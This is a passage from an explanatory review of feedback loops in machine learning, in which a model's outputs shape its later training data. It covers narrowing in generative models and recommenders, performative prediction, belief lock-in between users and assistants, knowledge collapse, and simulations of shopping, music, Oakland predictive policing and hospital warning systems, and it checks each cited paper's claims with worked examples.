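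Independent data limits the effect. If half of each round's training data consists of independent pictures, evenly split between the styles, A settles at 58 percent. If only a tenth is independent, A settles at 86 percent. Ferbach and colleagues give a general bound. Their formulas imply that if there are λ selected outputs per independent example, and λ is below 1/(K − 1), no kind of output can become more than 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)) times as common as it is in the independent data. With four pictures to choose from (K = 4), the bound applies only while selected pictures make up less than a quarter of the training data. If they make up a sixth, no kind of picture can become more than 2.5 times as common. The bound is conservative, since A settled well short of 100 percent even when nine-tenths of the data came from selection.

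The analysis so far assumes that users' tastes are fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends it to tastes that change with the model's outputs. Those tastes can then drift too, although real data still has a stabilizing effect.

### Recommenders built on transformers

*LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) looks for causes of narrowing inside the transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. Some newer recommenders also use transformers to predict a user's next purchase or video from earlier ones. A mechanism called attention gives each item in the user's history a relevance score, then weights the item in proportion to e raised to that score. An item that scores one point higher than another therefore gets 2.7 times the weight, and one that scores two points higher gets 7.4 times.

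According to Han and colleagues, early in training the model adjusts an item's score faster the more often the item appears in the data. Small differences in frequency become differences in score, which the exponential magnifies. For two items that fit the current request about equally well, the ratio of their attention weights is at least the ratio of their frequencies times e^(c × d), apart from a small correction, where d is the difference between the two frequencies and c grows with the number and size of the training steps. If the frequencies are 60 and 40 percent and c is 5 (an illustrative value), the ratio grows from 1.5 to about 1.5 × e^(5 × 0.2) ≈ 4.1. The more common item then receives about 80 percent of the attention instead of 60.

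This result depends on the early advantage surviving until training ends, which Han and colleagues assume rather than prove. They argue that developers often stop training when the average error stops falling, before the model has learned rare items properly. They also analyse a single attention unit and treat its weights as a proxy for what the system recommends, and they acknowledge that the rest of the network could weaken or strengthen the effect.

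Han and colleagues analyze retraining in their Proposition 4. In a given situation, some users choose for themselves and others accept the AI's choice, which is sampled from the previous model. The next model picks each option as often as it appears in the combined data. Han and colleagues prove that the choices become more concentrated every round, and conclude that long-run diversity depends on the share of choices that users make themselves.

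The formula in their appendix, however, shows that the concentration soon levels off. If α is the share of choices left to the AI, the chance that two choices differ settles at its original value times

(1 − 1/N) × (1 + α) / (1 + α + α/N).

| Users' own choices | Choices left to the AI | Variety left in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 87.1% |
| 10 | 90 | 85.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 98.7% |
| 100 | 900 | 98.5% |

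In this formula, the result depends far more on the number of users who choose for themselves than on their share. Raising the share of AI choices from half to nine-tenths hardly changes it. The effect may be weaker still, because the main text describes the users' choices as new in every round, while the proof reuses the same ones. With new choices each round, the last row of the table would be 99.5 percent, and variety would recover slightly after the first round instead of continuing to fall.

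Proposition 4 therefore describes loss by chance, which is mild unless very few people choose for themselves. Magnifying frequent items would be more serious because it shifts the shares in the same direction every time, but Proposition 4 leaves this out by assuming that the model copies the shares exactly. Combining the two gives a much larger shift. If half the users keep choosing A 60 percent of the time, the other half follow the AI, and its recommendations match the attention weights with c = 5, the record settles at about 79 percent A and the AI recommends A about 99 percent of the time. In that case the share of independent users does matter, as Han and colleagues say.

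### When repeated retraining settles

A prediction can change the data even if nobody stores the prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges customers more if it expects them to default, which makes default more likely. Suppose a customer's risk of default is 5 percent plus half the risk the bank predicts. If the bank first predicts 5 percent, it observes 7.5 percent. It then retrains, predicts 7.5 percent and observes 8.75 percent. With further retraining, both figures approach 10 percent, where the prediction matches the outcome and retraining changes nothing.

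Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that no other model would have a lower error on the data that this model's use produces. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model under three conditions. A small change in the model must cause only a small change in the data. The error must be smooth, so that its slope never changes abruptly, and strongly convex, so that it curves upwards in every direction from a single best model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never reach a stable model. For instance, if the customer's risk rose by 1.2 points for every point the bank predicted, each round of retraining would push the prediction further up. Large neural networks do not generally meet the convexity condition, so the theorem does not guarantee that retraining them will lead to a stable model.

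A stable model is not necessarily the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin. Suppose that for one type of toss the chance of heads is 60 percent plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50 percent, and that the other type mirrors this for tails. Retraining moves a prediction of 60 percent to 62, then 62.4, until it settles at 62.5, where the average squared error is 0.2344. Predicting 66.7 percent would lower the error to 0.2333, even though the true chance of heads would then be only 63.3 percent, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and the most accurate models lie close together if the error is strongly convex and there are limits on how sharply the error and the data respond to changes.

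Accuracy may also be the wrong goal. The bank's prediction of 10 percent is correct, but the prediction itself causes half of that risk.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when a model strongly influences the data. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with the highest predictions. Watch time is then s plus β times the prediction, where s depends on the video's quality and β is the strength of the prediction's influence. If β is between −1 and 1, repeated retraining brings the prediction to s/(1 − β). If the influence is stronger, the developer can still make retraining settle by adding a large enough penalty that shrinks every prediction. If β is the same for every video, the final predictions rank the videos by quality, however weak the effect of quality was to begin with.

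This no longer holds if promotion helps some videos more than others, a case Hardt's formulas also cover. Suppose quality alone would earn one video 10 minutes and another 8, and β is 0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Retraining settles at 10/0.8 = 12.5 minutes for the better video and 8/0.4 = 20 for the worse one. Both predictions are correct, and the platform keeps promoting the worse video above the better one.

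## Theory: users who trust the system they teach

In the models so far, users follow advice, copy the record or keep the answers they like, but their confidence in their beliefs plays no part. Qiu and colleagues make confidence central to their model of lock-in, a state in which contrary evidence no longer dislodges a dominant belief. A population could lock in a false belief, such as the idea that the sun goes round the earth, or a harmful value, such as the acceptance of slavery, but the mathematical model covers only questions that have a right answer.

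### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two people want to know how long a battery lasts. Each has tested it ten times and tells an assistant the result. The assistant pools the reports and gives both of them an estimate based on 20 tests. Each user mistakes this for new evidence and adds it to their own ten tests, although the 20 already include those ten. Both now think their estimate rests on 30 tests. They report this to the assistant, which counts 60 tests in total, and each user again adds their own ten to reach 70. One more exchange brings them to 150, although only the original 20 tests were ever run.

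The model has one assistant and N − 1 users. In every round, each user makes a new measurement of an unknown quantity, with random error but no bias. A belief consists of an estimate and a weight, the number of measurements that the estimate supposedly rests on. (Qiu and colleagues use precision, the reciprocal of the variance, which is proportional to this number.)

Two trust parameters determine how much weight a belief keeps when it passes from one party to the other. The assistant's trust in each user is λ₁, and each user's trust in the assistant is λ₂. A trust of 1 takes the stated weight at face value, a trust of 0.1 counts only a tenth of it, and a trust above 1 counts more than the belief claims. Two things happen in each round:

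1. The assistant multiplies the weight of each user's latest belief by λ₁, adds up the results, and averages the users' estimates in proportion to these weights.
2. Each user multiplies the weight of the assistant's latest answer by λ₂, adds it to the number of their own measurements, and averages the two estimates in the same way.

Users report everything they believe, including what they learned from the assistant. On each round trip, the weight in circulation is therefore multiplied by

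(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this product is 1 or less, the users' estimates converge on the truth. If it is greater than 1, they settle on some other value with probability 1. With 100 users and one assistant (N = 101), trusts of 0.1 on both sides give exactly 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so slightly more trust on either side is enough for lock-in. When users differ, the sum of λ₁ × λ₂ over all users replaces the product. Ten influential users with trusts of 0.5 on both sides would be enough for lock-in, since 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5.

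The theorem as printed mistakenly states that the average of a user's own measurements will not converge on the truth if there is too much trust. That average doesn't depend on the assistant, so by the law of large numbers it always converges. The proof in the appendix deals with the combined belief, which includes the assistant's answer, and the result holds for that belief. Users in the model who have locked in a false belief therefore still have their own measurements, which would correct it.

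### Whether real users would cross the threshold

Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, but how weak it is depends on how the assistant combines what many people tell it. If it adds up their evidence at face value (λ₁ = 1), lock-in among 100 users requires a trust λ₂ of only slightly more than 0.01. If it averages their evidence, so that its answer carries the weight of one typical user, then λ₁ = 1/(N − 1) and the number of users cancels out. The product is then λ₂, so lock-in requires λ₂ above 1, which means users give the assistant's answer more than its stated weight.

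In a footnote, Qiu and colleagues say that very large groups do not automatically meet the condition, because people trust a group less as it grows. A poll of five million people, they say, may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. This is plausible, but the effect of adding users depends on how fast trust falls. If it falls in proportion to the size of the group, adding users never brings lock-in closer. If the assistant's trust in each user fell only with the square root of the number of users, λ₂ would have to exceed 0.1 with 100 users but only about 0.0004 with five million. The model doesn't determine which rate is more realistic, and Qiu and colleagues do not estimate either kind of trust for an actual chatbot.

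### How false the belief is, and how long it lasts

The model's equations also show how wrong the users end up. The table assumes that there are 100 users and that the assistant makes no measurements. After 200 rounds, the users have made 20,000 measurements in total.

| (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ | Measurements each user thinks the belief rests on after 200 rounds | Typical error in the long run, compared with that of one measurement |
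|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,820 | 0 |
| 1 | 10,100 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 3 million | 1.5% |
| 2 | 5 × 10³⁰ | 4% |

Above the threshold, users become far too confident, but their estimate is quite good. At a product of 1.1, it is as accurate as the average of about 4,200 independent measurements, far more than one person could easily make alone. The belief counts as false under the theorem because it never becomes exactly right, however many measurements follow.

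The result is more worrying if the early evidence is biased, a case the model excludes. At a product of 1.1, each measurement eventually counts about 9 percent less than one made two rounds earlier, so early evidence dominates permanently. If everyone relies on the same faulty instrument for the first 20 rounds and on a good one afterward, about 61 percent of the faulty instrument's error remains in the shared belief forever. For a user working alone, the error would shrink to 10 percent of its original size after 200 rounds and 1 percent after 2,000.

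The claim that lock-in lasts forever despite new evidence assumes that trust never falls. Suppose that after those 200 rounds the users more than halve their trust in the assistant, bringing the product down to 0.5 and ending the lock-in. The old weight then halves on every round trip, and within 40 more rounds only about 9 percent of the instrument's error remains. Qiu and colleagues extend their theorem to trust that changes over time, but only if the product always stays above the threshold.

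The users have good reason to lose trust in the assistant, since their own measurements keep differing from what it tells them, but the model gives them no way to act on this. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out fact-checking and abilities that a language model acquires independently of people. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues that includes something close to fact-checking. Its AI system tracks the population's average, and people can copy it or learn for themselves. Copying takes little effort, but on its own it leaves the population no better off, a result known as Rogers' paradox. The population does benefit when people can override the AI after copying something that failed and learn again for themselves.

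### A hundred simulated Reddit users

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They took four opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. One was that Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis. A hundred agents, all copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, each received an opinion on the topic. Every round, each agent consulted an "authority", also GPT-4.1 Nano, which received the group's opinions and replied with one of its own. The agent then restated its view in under ten words. The larger GPT-4.1 placed each view on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

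On all four topics, the views converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, they started in two camps, with an overall average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds were clustered tightly around 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report convergence on extreme views across eight runs.

Users in the mathematical model take averages, so two equal camps would meet near the middle. Something other than averaging must have moved the agents to one end, and the published prompts contain several possible causes. Under one prompt, the authority had to choose whichever existing belief best represented its own, which rules out averaging. Another required the agents to take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. It also stated that the authority had expertise and specified how much to trust it.

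Chance may explain part of the convergence. According to the main text, the authority received every agent's belief, but in the published logs it receives five at a time. If each of 100 agents only copied a random view from the previous round, about 87 percent of the variety would disappear in 200 rounds, because rare answers are lost by chance, as described in the previous section.

The model's own opinions might also explain the movement in the group's views. In one logged exchange, an agent thought that Ginsburg had lost her legacy through pride. The authority replied that her decision reflected resilience and dedication, and the agent switched sides after this one consultation, although its prompt gave it only "slightly elevated" trust. Since the same model played the agents and the authority, any leaning it had could affect both in every round. A control run with an authority that never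 saw the group's views would show how much of the movement depends on the feedback loop. Repeating each topic many times would also help, because the runs would keep ending on the same side if the model had a leaning, rather than splitting between sides by chance.

Convergence alone does not show lock-in, because users in the mathematical model also come to agree below the threshold, where they agree on the truth. To show lock-in, the simulated agents would have to keep their view after seeing good evidence against it, but they received no new evidence. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include it. They also looked for a loss of diversity in logs of real conversations with ChatGPT.

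### Knowledge collapse

People can lose rare knowledge if they stop looking for it, even if they believe nothing false. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models a community in which AI makes common knowledge easier to get. The model represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with familiar ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to invest in a random sample from the whole curve, make a smaller investment in an AI sample from the middle, or do nothing. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge, and the reward for a new sample depends on how much closer it brings public knowledge to the true curve.

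This model contains a balancing loop. If everyone uses AI, public knowledge loses its tails, so a sample from the tails earns more, and some people should go back to paying full price for samples that don't come from AI. People estimate the value of each source from past rewards, and the faster they update these estimates, the better the tails survive.

Generational change weakens this correction. Every ten rounds in the default version, a new generation takes current public knowledge to be all there is, and even its full-price samples come from that range. After nine generations, Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. It is 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they are 20 percent cheaper and 0.40 when they are half price. The main result is that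 a 20 percent discount leaves public knowledge 2.3 times further from the truth. (For the half-price case the April 2024 version gives a ratio of 3.2, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.)

The results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the AI, by default, supplies only samples within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which excludes more than 40 percent of the curve. When Peterson widens the limit to two standard deviations, which excludes about 5 percent, the effect is minimal. The second is that a new generation's range can stay the same or shrink but never widen, although in reality a later generation can reopen an archive. The progressive collapse comes from this rule, because without generational change, public knowledge loses some of its tails and then stays stable.

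Peterson gives some evidence that AI answers underrepresent the tails. He asked two small models from 2023, Phi-2 and Llama 2 13B, to list twenty languages, 100 times each. They named Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although by his figures slightly more people use sign languages than speak Italian. But a list of twenty has to leave out most languages, and someone who asked directly about sign languages might get a good answer.

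The AI in this model never retrains. The feedback happens through people's sense of what is worth knowing, although Peterson suggests that the generations in his model could also represent AI systems that summarize one another's work. The model also counts every sample equally towards public knowledge, so nobody in it checks claims or gives more weight to careful research.

Economists have since used the same term for a different model. According to *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a research brief from MIT's Stone Center, Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar assume that people who study a problem for themselves also add to general knowledge. In their model, AI agents that do this work for people weaken the incentive to study, and society's useful general knowledge may gradually disappear. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticizes a model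 with this mechanism because its result depends on how sharply people reduce their own efforts, which the model's creators did not measure. It also questions the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge.

### Settling for the default answer

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, study tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing an article in a style the user likes. In their model, users know what they want, but explaining it takes effort. The assistant combines the user's message with information about how preferences vary across the population. The vaguer the message, the closer the result is to the average preference. Users weigh the effort of writing a precise message against the mismatch a vaguer one would produce.

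Suppose users' preferred article lengths follow a normal distribution with an average of 1,000 words and a standard deviation of 200. With the weight on effort that Castro and colleagues use in their plots (λ = 1), the 61 percent of users who want between about 827 and 1,173 words accept the default of 1,000 without explaining anything. Someone who wants 1,400 words writes a fairly precise message and gets about 1,310 on average.

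Users who only just accept the default lose the most. A user who wants 1,170 words gets a result that is off by 170 words, while the user who wants 1,400 typically gets one that is off by about 120. Across all users, results vary less than preferences do, even though the assistant makes no mistakes and everyone chooses sensibly.

The developer then trains the next assistant on these results. Because they vary less, the assistant gives less weight to unusual requests. If the expected spread of lengths fell by half and kept its bell shape, the message that used to produce 1,310 words would produce about 1,190. Users would need a more precise message to get the old result, and some would decide it was no longer worth the effort. Their default articles become training data and further reduce the variety of the next assistant's output. Castro and colleagues call this a homogenization "death spiral".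 In their simulations, some results also clustered around a few lengths other than the average, which slowed the loss of variety.

The spiral's outcome depends on the people with the most unusual tastes. If everyone must use the assistant and no preference lies beyond some fixed distance from the average, every result becomes identical after a finite number of rounds. If there is no such limit and the variance is finite, some users always find it worth explaining themselves, so results never become identical in a finite number of rounds, although variety may still shrink towards zero. Real article lengths have limits, so the first finding seems more relevant. But it doesn't show how many rounds collapse takes, and it requires all the training data to come from people using the assistant.

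Castro and colleagues show that variety stays above some positive level if users can do the work themselves with a fixed amount of effort. As the assistant becomes more generic, people with unusual tastes give up on it and write their own articles. These articles enter the record and make the next assistant more flexible, which brings some of those people back. In simulations, variety fell and recovered in cycles. The recovery works best if developers can collect the articles that people write alone. If developers collect only some of these articles, variety falls faster.

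A developer could also train the assistant to expect slightly more unusual tastes than people have. When everyone uses the assistant, this improves the average user's result, and users who accept the default lose almost nothing. However, user satisfaction is a poor guide to slant. If the default moved from 1,000 words to 1,010, nearly half of users would be closer to what they wanted and the rest would be further away. Average satisfaction would barely change, even though most articles became longer.

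The model leaves out fact-checking because it contains no facts to check, and it assumes that tastes never change. The user who wanted 1,400 words still wants 1,400 after years of 1,000-word articles. Variety can therefore recover fully if explaining preferences becomes easier quickly enough. After a complete collapse, making it easier no longer helps, because an assistant trained only on 1,000-word articles treats every other length as impossible. The user who wants 1,400 words then has to write the article without the assistant.

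## Simulations with shopping, music, police and hospital data

The urn and most of the other models so far start from invented records, but researchers can also start from real ones. They train a system on real purchases, crimes or hospital stays, let it advise simulated people, add the simulated results to the data, retrain the system and repeat. They can run the same two years several times at different adoption rates, which no company can do with its customers. But the real data supply only the starting point, and the researchers' rule for how the simulated people behave can affect the results as much as the system does.

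### Two years of shopping and listening

Barlacchi and colleagues used two sets of real records. One contains the 2018 to 2020 Amazon purchases of American customers who volunteered their order histories. The other contains listening records from 2006 to 2008 from Last.fm, which logs the music its users play. After removing people who were active for fewer than three months in any year, they had 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items from Amazon, and 366 listeners and 9,254 artists from Last.fm. The Amazon items seem to be product categories, since the full dataset has 939,082 products in 1,871 categories and the paper's examples include "coffee".

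The researchers trained and tuned eight types of recommender on the first six months of data, then simulated the next 24 months day by day. Each simulated user makes as many choices each day as the real user did. The adoption rate is the probability that a choice comes from a list of 20 recommended items, from which the user is more likely to pick items with higher scores. Otherwise the user chooses unaided. At the end of every month, the researchers retrained the recommender on the choices so far, except that in the second year they kept only the latest twelve months and the original training data. They tested adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, with five runs of each combination.

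The aim was to re-examine the diversity paradox, in which recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but the population's less varied overall. Some earlier studies report both effects, while others, including research on Spotify, find that recommendations narrow what individuals listen to.

After the 24 months, the runs with full adoption differed from those with none as follows. Overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of items that two users have both chosen divided by the number that at least one of them has chosen.

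| From no adoption to full adoption | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Evenness of each person's consumption | Little change or a modest rise | Sharp rise |
| Evenness across all items | Falls with most recommenders | Little change |
| Overlap between users | More than doubles with three recommenders | Rises by 15 percent at most |

The choice of recommender made a large difference. With SpectralCF, which looks for patterns in the whole network of users and items, the collective Gini coefficient on Amazon rose from 0.71 to 0.95. Coffee, the most popular item in one of the paper's examples, sold 36 percent more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while sales of all the other items shown fell, by up to 86 percent. ItemKNN, which recommends items that often occur together with a user's earlier choices, also sent buyers to less popular items. On Last.fm, it increased diversity for both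 individuals and the population.

### Would diversity have fallen anyway?

Barlacchi and colleagues then followed each run through time. At every adoption rate and in both datasets, the average individual Gini coefficient rose throughout the 24 months, so people's consumption became less even. The rise was nearly linear on Amazon, while on Last.fm it slowed after a fast start. A higher adoption rate made consumption more even at the start but hardly changed the trend. They conclude that the gain in individual diversity is "illusory" and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

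However, the adoption rates they tested include zero, at which nobody takes a recommendation. They report the rise for all adoption rates, so individual diversity apparently fell along a similar path even in those runs, where the recommender can't have caused the decline.

Under the rule for unaided choices, a user picks from a set of items. Of these, 40 percent are the month's most popular items, 40 percent are the user's most frequent purchases and 20 percent are random items the user has never bought. The user favours popular items within this set, and the strength of this preference is the user's Gini coefficient, which measures how uneven their purchases are. A user whose purchases become less even therefore favours popular items more, which can make the purchases less even still.

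The effect can be large. If one item has been bought 1,000 times and another 10 times, a user with a coefficient of 0.3 is about 4 times as likely to pick the popular item, and a user with a coefficient of 0.6 is 15 times as likely. These figures leave out a bonus for rare items and some random noise, and set the parameter for randomness to 1. These unaided users resemble the staff who copied the company's record in the first section, so a run with an adoption rate of zero still contains a feedback loop, though it doesn't pass through the recommender.

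This can't be the whole explanation, because at an adoption rate of 1 nobody uses the unaided rule, and diversity fell there as well. The way purchases add up could lower diversity in every run. For example, suppose a shopper always has a 50 percent chance of buying coffee and a 10 percent chance of buying each of five other items. After two purchases, the shopper's Gini coefficient is 0, since the record holds either one item twice or two items once each. After thousands of purchases it will be close to 0.33, although the shopper's tastes never changed. Barlacchi and colleagues define the coefficient over a user's consumption history, which gets longer every month, so part of the rise probably comes from the longer record alone. A control run in which the simulated users keep fixed tastes would show how large that part is.

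Comparing different adoption rates at the same date is a better test of what recommendations do, because the same people make the same number of purchases in each run. In that comparison, recommendations made individual consumption more even, strongly on Last.fm and slightly on Amazon. They also made Amazon's total sales more concentrated. Shopping therefore still shows a weak version of the diversity paradox, in which individual consumption becomes more varied while total consumption becomes more concentrated. For music, the increase in total concentration mostly disappears. These results also depend on how the simulation assumes people choose without recommendations. Real shoppers who explored more than the simulated ones would gain less variety from recommendations, or lose some.

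In the Last.fm simulation with SpectralCF, the number of listeners for each artist hardly changed, so the more even consumption did not come from new discoveries. Barlacchi and colleagues interpret this as people spreading their listening more evenly over artists they already played.

The population-level changes slowed over time in both datasets, which looks more like a bounded shift than a runaway one. With only 24 rounds of retraining, though, it is hard to tell whether the changes stopped or just became slow.

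### What retraining adds

Barlacchi and colleagues retrained the recommender in every run, so comparing adoption rates shows the effect of recommendations but not of retraining. Their accuracy tests, run before the simulation began, suggest that much of the concentration would have occurred without a feedback loop. These tests include item coverage, normally defined as the share of all items that appear in at least one user's recommendations. On the Amazon data, the recommender SpectralCF covered 1.7 percent of the items, or about 25 of the 1,448. DCN-V2 and BPR covered 4.1 and 7.5 percent, and the remaining five recommenders covered at least 39 percent. The three with the lowest coverage also concentrated sales most sharply as adoption rose. A recommender that offers everybody the same 25 items will concentrate sales in its first month, even if nobody retrains it.

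In an earlier simulation, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) tried to separate the two effects by comparing recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained every round. They used 100 invented users rather than real records. Each user picks one item per round, never the same one twice, and ten new items appear every round. Each user's enjoyment of each item is fixed, and users can predict it almost perfectly. But they also prefer items near the top of the list, so strongly that an item in tenth place must be worth 6.3 times as much to them as the item in first place to compete with it.

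In the version with a single training, users chose among new items in random order for 50 rounds. The researchers then trained the recommender and watched for another 50 rounds. In the other version, the random period lasted ten rounds, and the researchers retrained the recommender in each of the next 90. They paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much their choices overlapped. They then subtracted the overlap that an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences would have produced. This is a sensible baseline because people with similar tastes ought to choose some of the same things.

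After a single training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, and then the difference faded. With repeated retraining, the difference kept growing for all four realistic recommenders, without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. When Chaney and colleagues paired users at random instead, a recommender that ranked items by popularity made them most alike. One that matched items to users by their attributes had the smallest effect, though still a larger one than the ideal recommender. Users who enjoyed their choices less than they would have under the ideal recommender also tended to be those whose choices had become too similar to their neighbours'.

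But the two versions differ in more than retraining. The repeatedly retrained recommenders started from 1,000 choices made without recommendations and influenced users for 90 rounds, while the others started from 5,000 and influenced users for 50. Recommenders could also suggest only items that existed when they were last trained, so those trained only once could never steer users towards the same new item. Some of the extra similarity may come from these differences rather than from the reuse of influenced choices. A cleaner test would retrain both groups equally often, but train one of them only on choices people made without recommendations.

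Independent data is the usual remedy in theory, but Chaney and colleagues did not test whether adding random suggestions to a trained recommender, in varying amounts, would stop the narrowing. They did include a recommender that ranked items at random, and it did not make users more alike than the ideal, but it was a baseline for comparison and made no personal recommendations. All their recommenders had new items mixed into their lists at random positions, and users still became too similar, so some random exposure was not enough in this set-up.

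In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues also tried weighting, which gives less influence to choices that the recommender made more likely. Weighting made users less alike and increased their enjoyment, but they reported no figures. Ensign and colleagues used the same idea when they divided crimes by the chance of a patrol.

### Drug patrols in Oakland

Police data pose a harder problem than shopping data because the police don't record every crime, whereas a shop records every sale. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined how far recorded crime differs from actual crime in Oakland, California, and how that difference would affect a patrol algorithm. They chose drug crime because public health surveys provide an estimate of it that doesn't depend on the police.

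The researchers first built a synthetic population, a list of imaginary residents that matches the city's real demographic make-up. They then used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users live in each square of a grid over the city. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland and varied mainly with population density. In the 2010 police records, however, neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

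Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records to see which squares it would have selected for extra patrols on each day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all groups.

The lopsided advice in this result came directly from lopsided records, without a feedback loop, because the algorithm's predictions never affected the records it used. To add a loop, the researchers assumed that police find 20 percent more crime in a square on days when the algorithm sends them there, and they fed the extra crimes into the next day's predictions. The ratio of predicted crime in targeted squares to predicted crime in other squares then rose above its level in the original run, and the predictions became increasingly concentrated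 in the squares the algorithm was already targeting.

The 20 percent is an assumption, and it limits how far the loop can go. The simulation adds a fifth to the crimes that police actually recorded, so no square can have more than 1.2 times its real number of entries. Crimes in the squares that the algorithm ignores still enter the record in full. In the urn model without residents' reports, by contrast, an area that gets no patrols adds nothing to the record, so its share can shrink to zero. The Oakland simulation therefore shows that the loop amplifies an existing bias, but it is not evidence of a runaway loop.

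Sources disagree about whether Oakland ever used PredPol. The Eticas Foundation's *Predictive Policing Oakland, California* says the city's police adopted it in 2015, but Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* describes the study as a test of how the program would perform if Oakland used it. The disagreement doesn't affect the simulation, because the records date from 2010 and 2011, when Oakland wasn't using PredPol by either account. The simulation can show how the algorithm responds to Oakland's records and what follows if patrols find extra crime, but not that patrols do find extra crime, that officers would go where the program sent them, or that any city's data became more biased as a result.

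In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum answered several objections, including that people don't always take drugs at home, so where drug users live is a poor guide to where drug crime happens. She replied that most drug use takes place indoors and that about 65 percent of the incidents in the data were for possession rather than dealing. She added that the simulated loop works the same way even if these estimates are wrong. She is right, because the extra 20 percent doesn't depend on them.

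Another objection was that PredPol does not predict drug crime. Lum answered that the argument applies to any crime that police record unevenly, and that software for predicting drug crime was in development. The size of the effect still depends on the type of crime. Someone whose car disappears will usually call the police, wherever the patrols are, but buyers and sellers of drugs have no reason to. Drug records therefore contain less data that doesn't depend on patrols than theft records do, so a feedback loop can distort them more. But Lum also points out that the share of victims who call the police differs between neighbourhoods, and in the urn model, uneven reporting can bias the record on its own.

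Studies of cities that did use such programs mostly looked at whether crime fell. In a commentary reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Lum and Isaac mention a study co-written by PredPol's founders, which reported a small reduction in property crime, and one by the RAND Corporation, which found no decline after police in Shreveport, Louisiana, introduced a similar tool. A third study looked at the Chicago police's "heat list" of people whom an algorithm rated as likely to be involved in violence. It found no evidence of fewer homicides but found that the list disproportionately targeted black residents.

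These results provide little evidence about the feedback loop, which depends on how the crimes police find on a program's patrols change its later predictions. The Markup (2021) reports that there have been few independent studies of any kind, because the companies have not released their raw data.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In the Oakland simulation, sending a patrol makes the prediction look more accurate, because the officers find more crime. A hospital warning can have the opposite effect. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to die, doctors may treat the patient more intensively, and the patient may survive. Such a prediction is self-defeating, meaning that acting on it makes it false, whereas acting on a self-fulfilling prediction makes it true.

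Warning systems are often meant to make self-defeating predictions, but these cause trouble when the hospital retrains the model on the results. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with certain symptoms die under ordinary care, but only 10 die with a stronger treatment. A model trained on old records predicts a 40 percent risk of death for them. Doctors give the stronger treatment to anyone whose predicted risk is above 20 percent, so only 10 of the next 100 patients die. If the hospital retrains the model on those patients alone, the predicted risk drops to 10 percent. Doctors go back to ordinary care, and 40 of the next 100 die. Retraining on those deaths and survivals raises the predicted risk to 40 percent again, and the cycle repeats.

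Keeping the old records makes the problem smaller but doesn't solve it. With 100 patients from before the model and 100 more in each round, the predicted risk falls from 40 percent to 25 and then to 20, which is no longer above the threshold. The next 100 patients therefore get ordinary care instead of the stronger treatment, as does every third group after that. This is a balancing loop that holds the predicted risk close to the threshold. On average, 20 patients in 100 die, compared with 10 if the model had never been retrained.

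*What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, by Eskenazi, describes a 2023 study in which Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this kind of loop using about 130,000 intensive care admissions from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. In the first of three scenarios, the hospital retrains a model that has already influenced care. Retraining can help at first by adapting the model to changed conditions, but it can also make the model worse because the new data include patients who looked very ill and recovered thanks to a warning.

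In the second scenario, a hospital uses one model to predict sepsis, a dangerous and sometimes fatal reaction to infection, and doctors use its predictions to prevent it. If the hospital later trains another model to predict deaths, the training data will understate the danger of the early signs of sepsis, because the first model has helped doctors prevent some of those deaths. In the third scenario, two models run at the same time, and acting on one model's predictions makes the other's out of date. In both scenarios, a model's data can be misleading even if its own advice never affected them.

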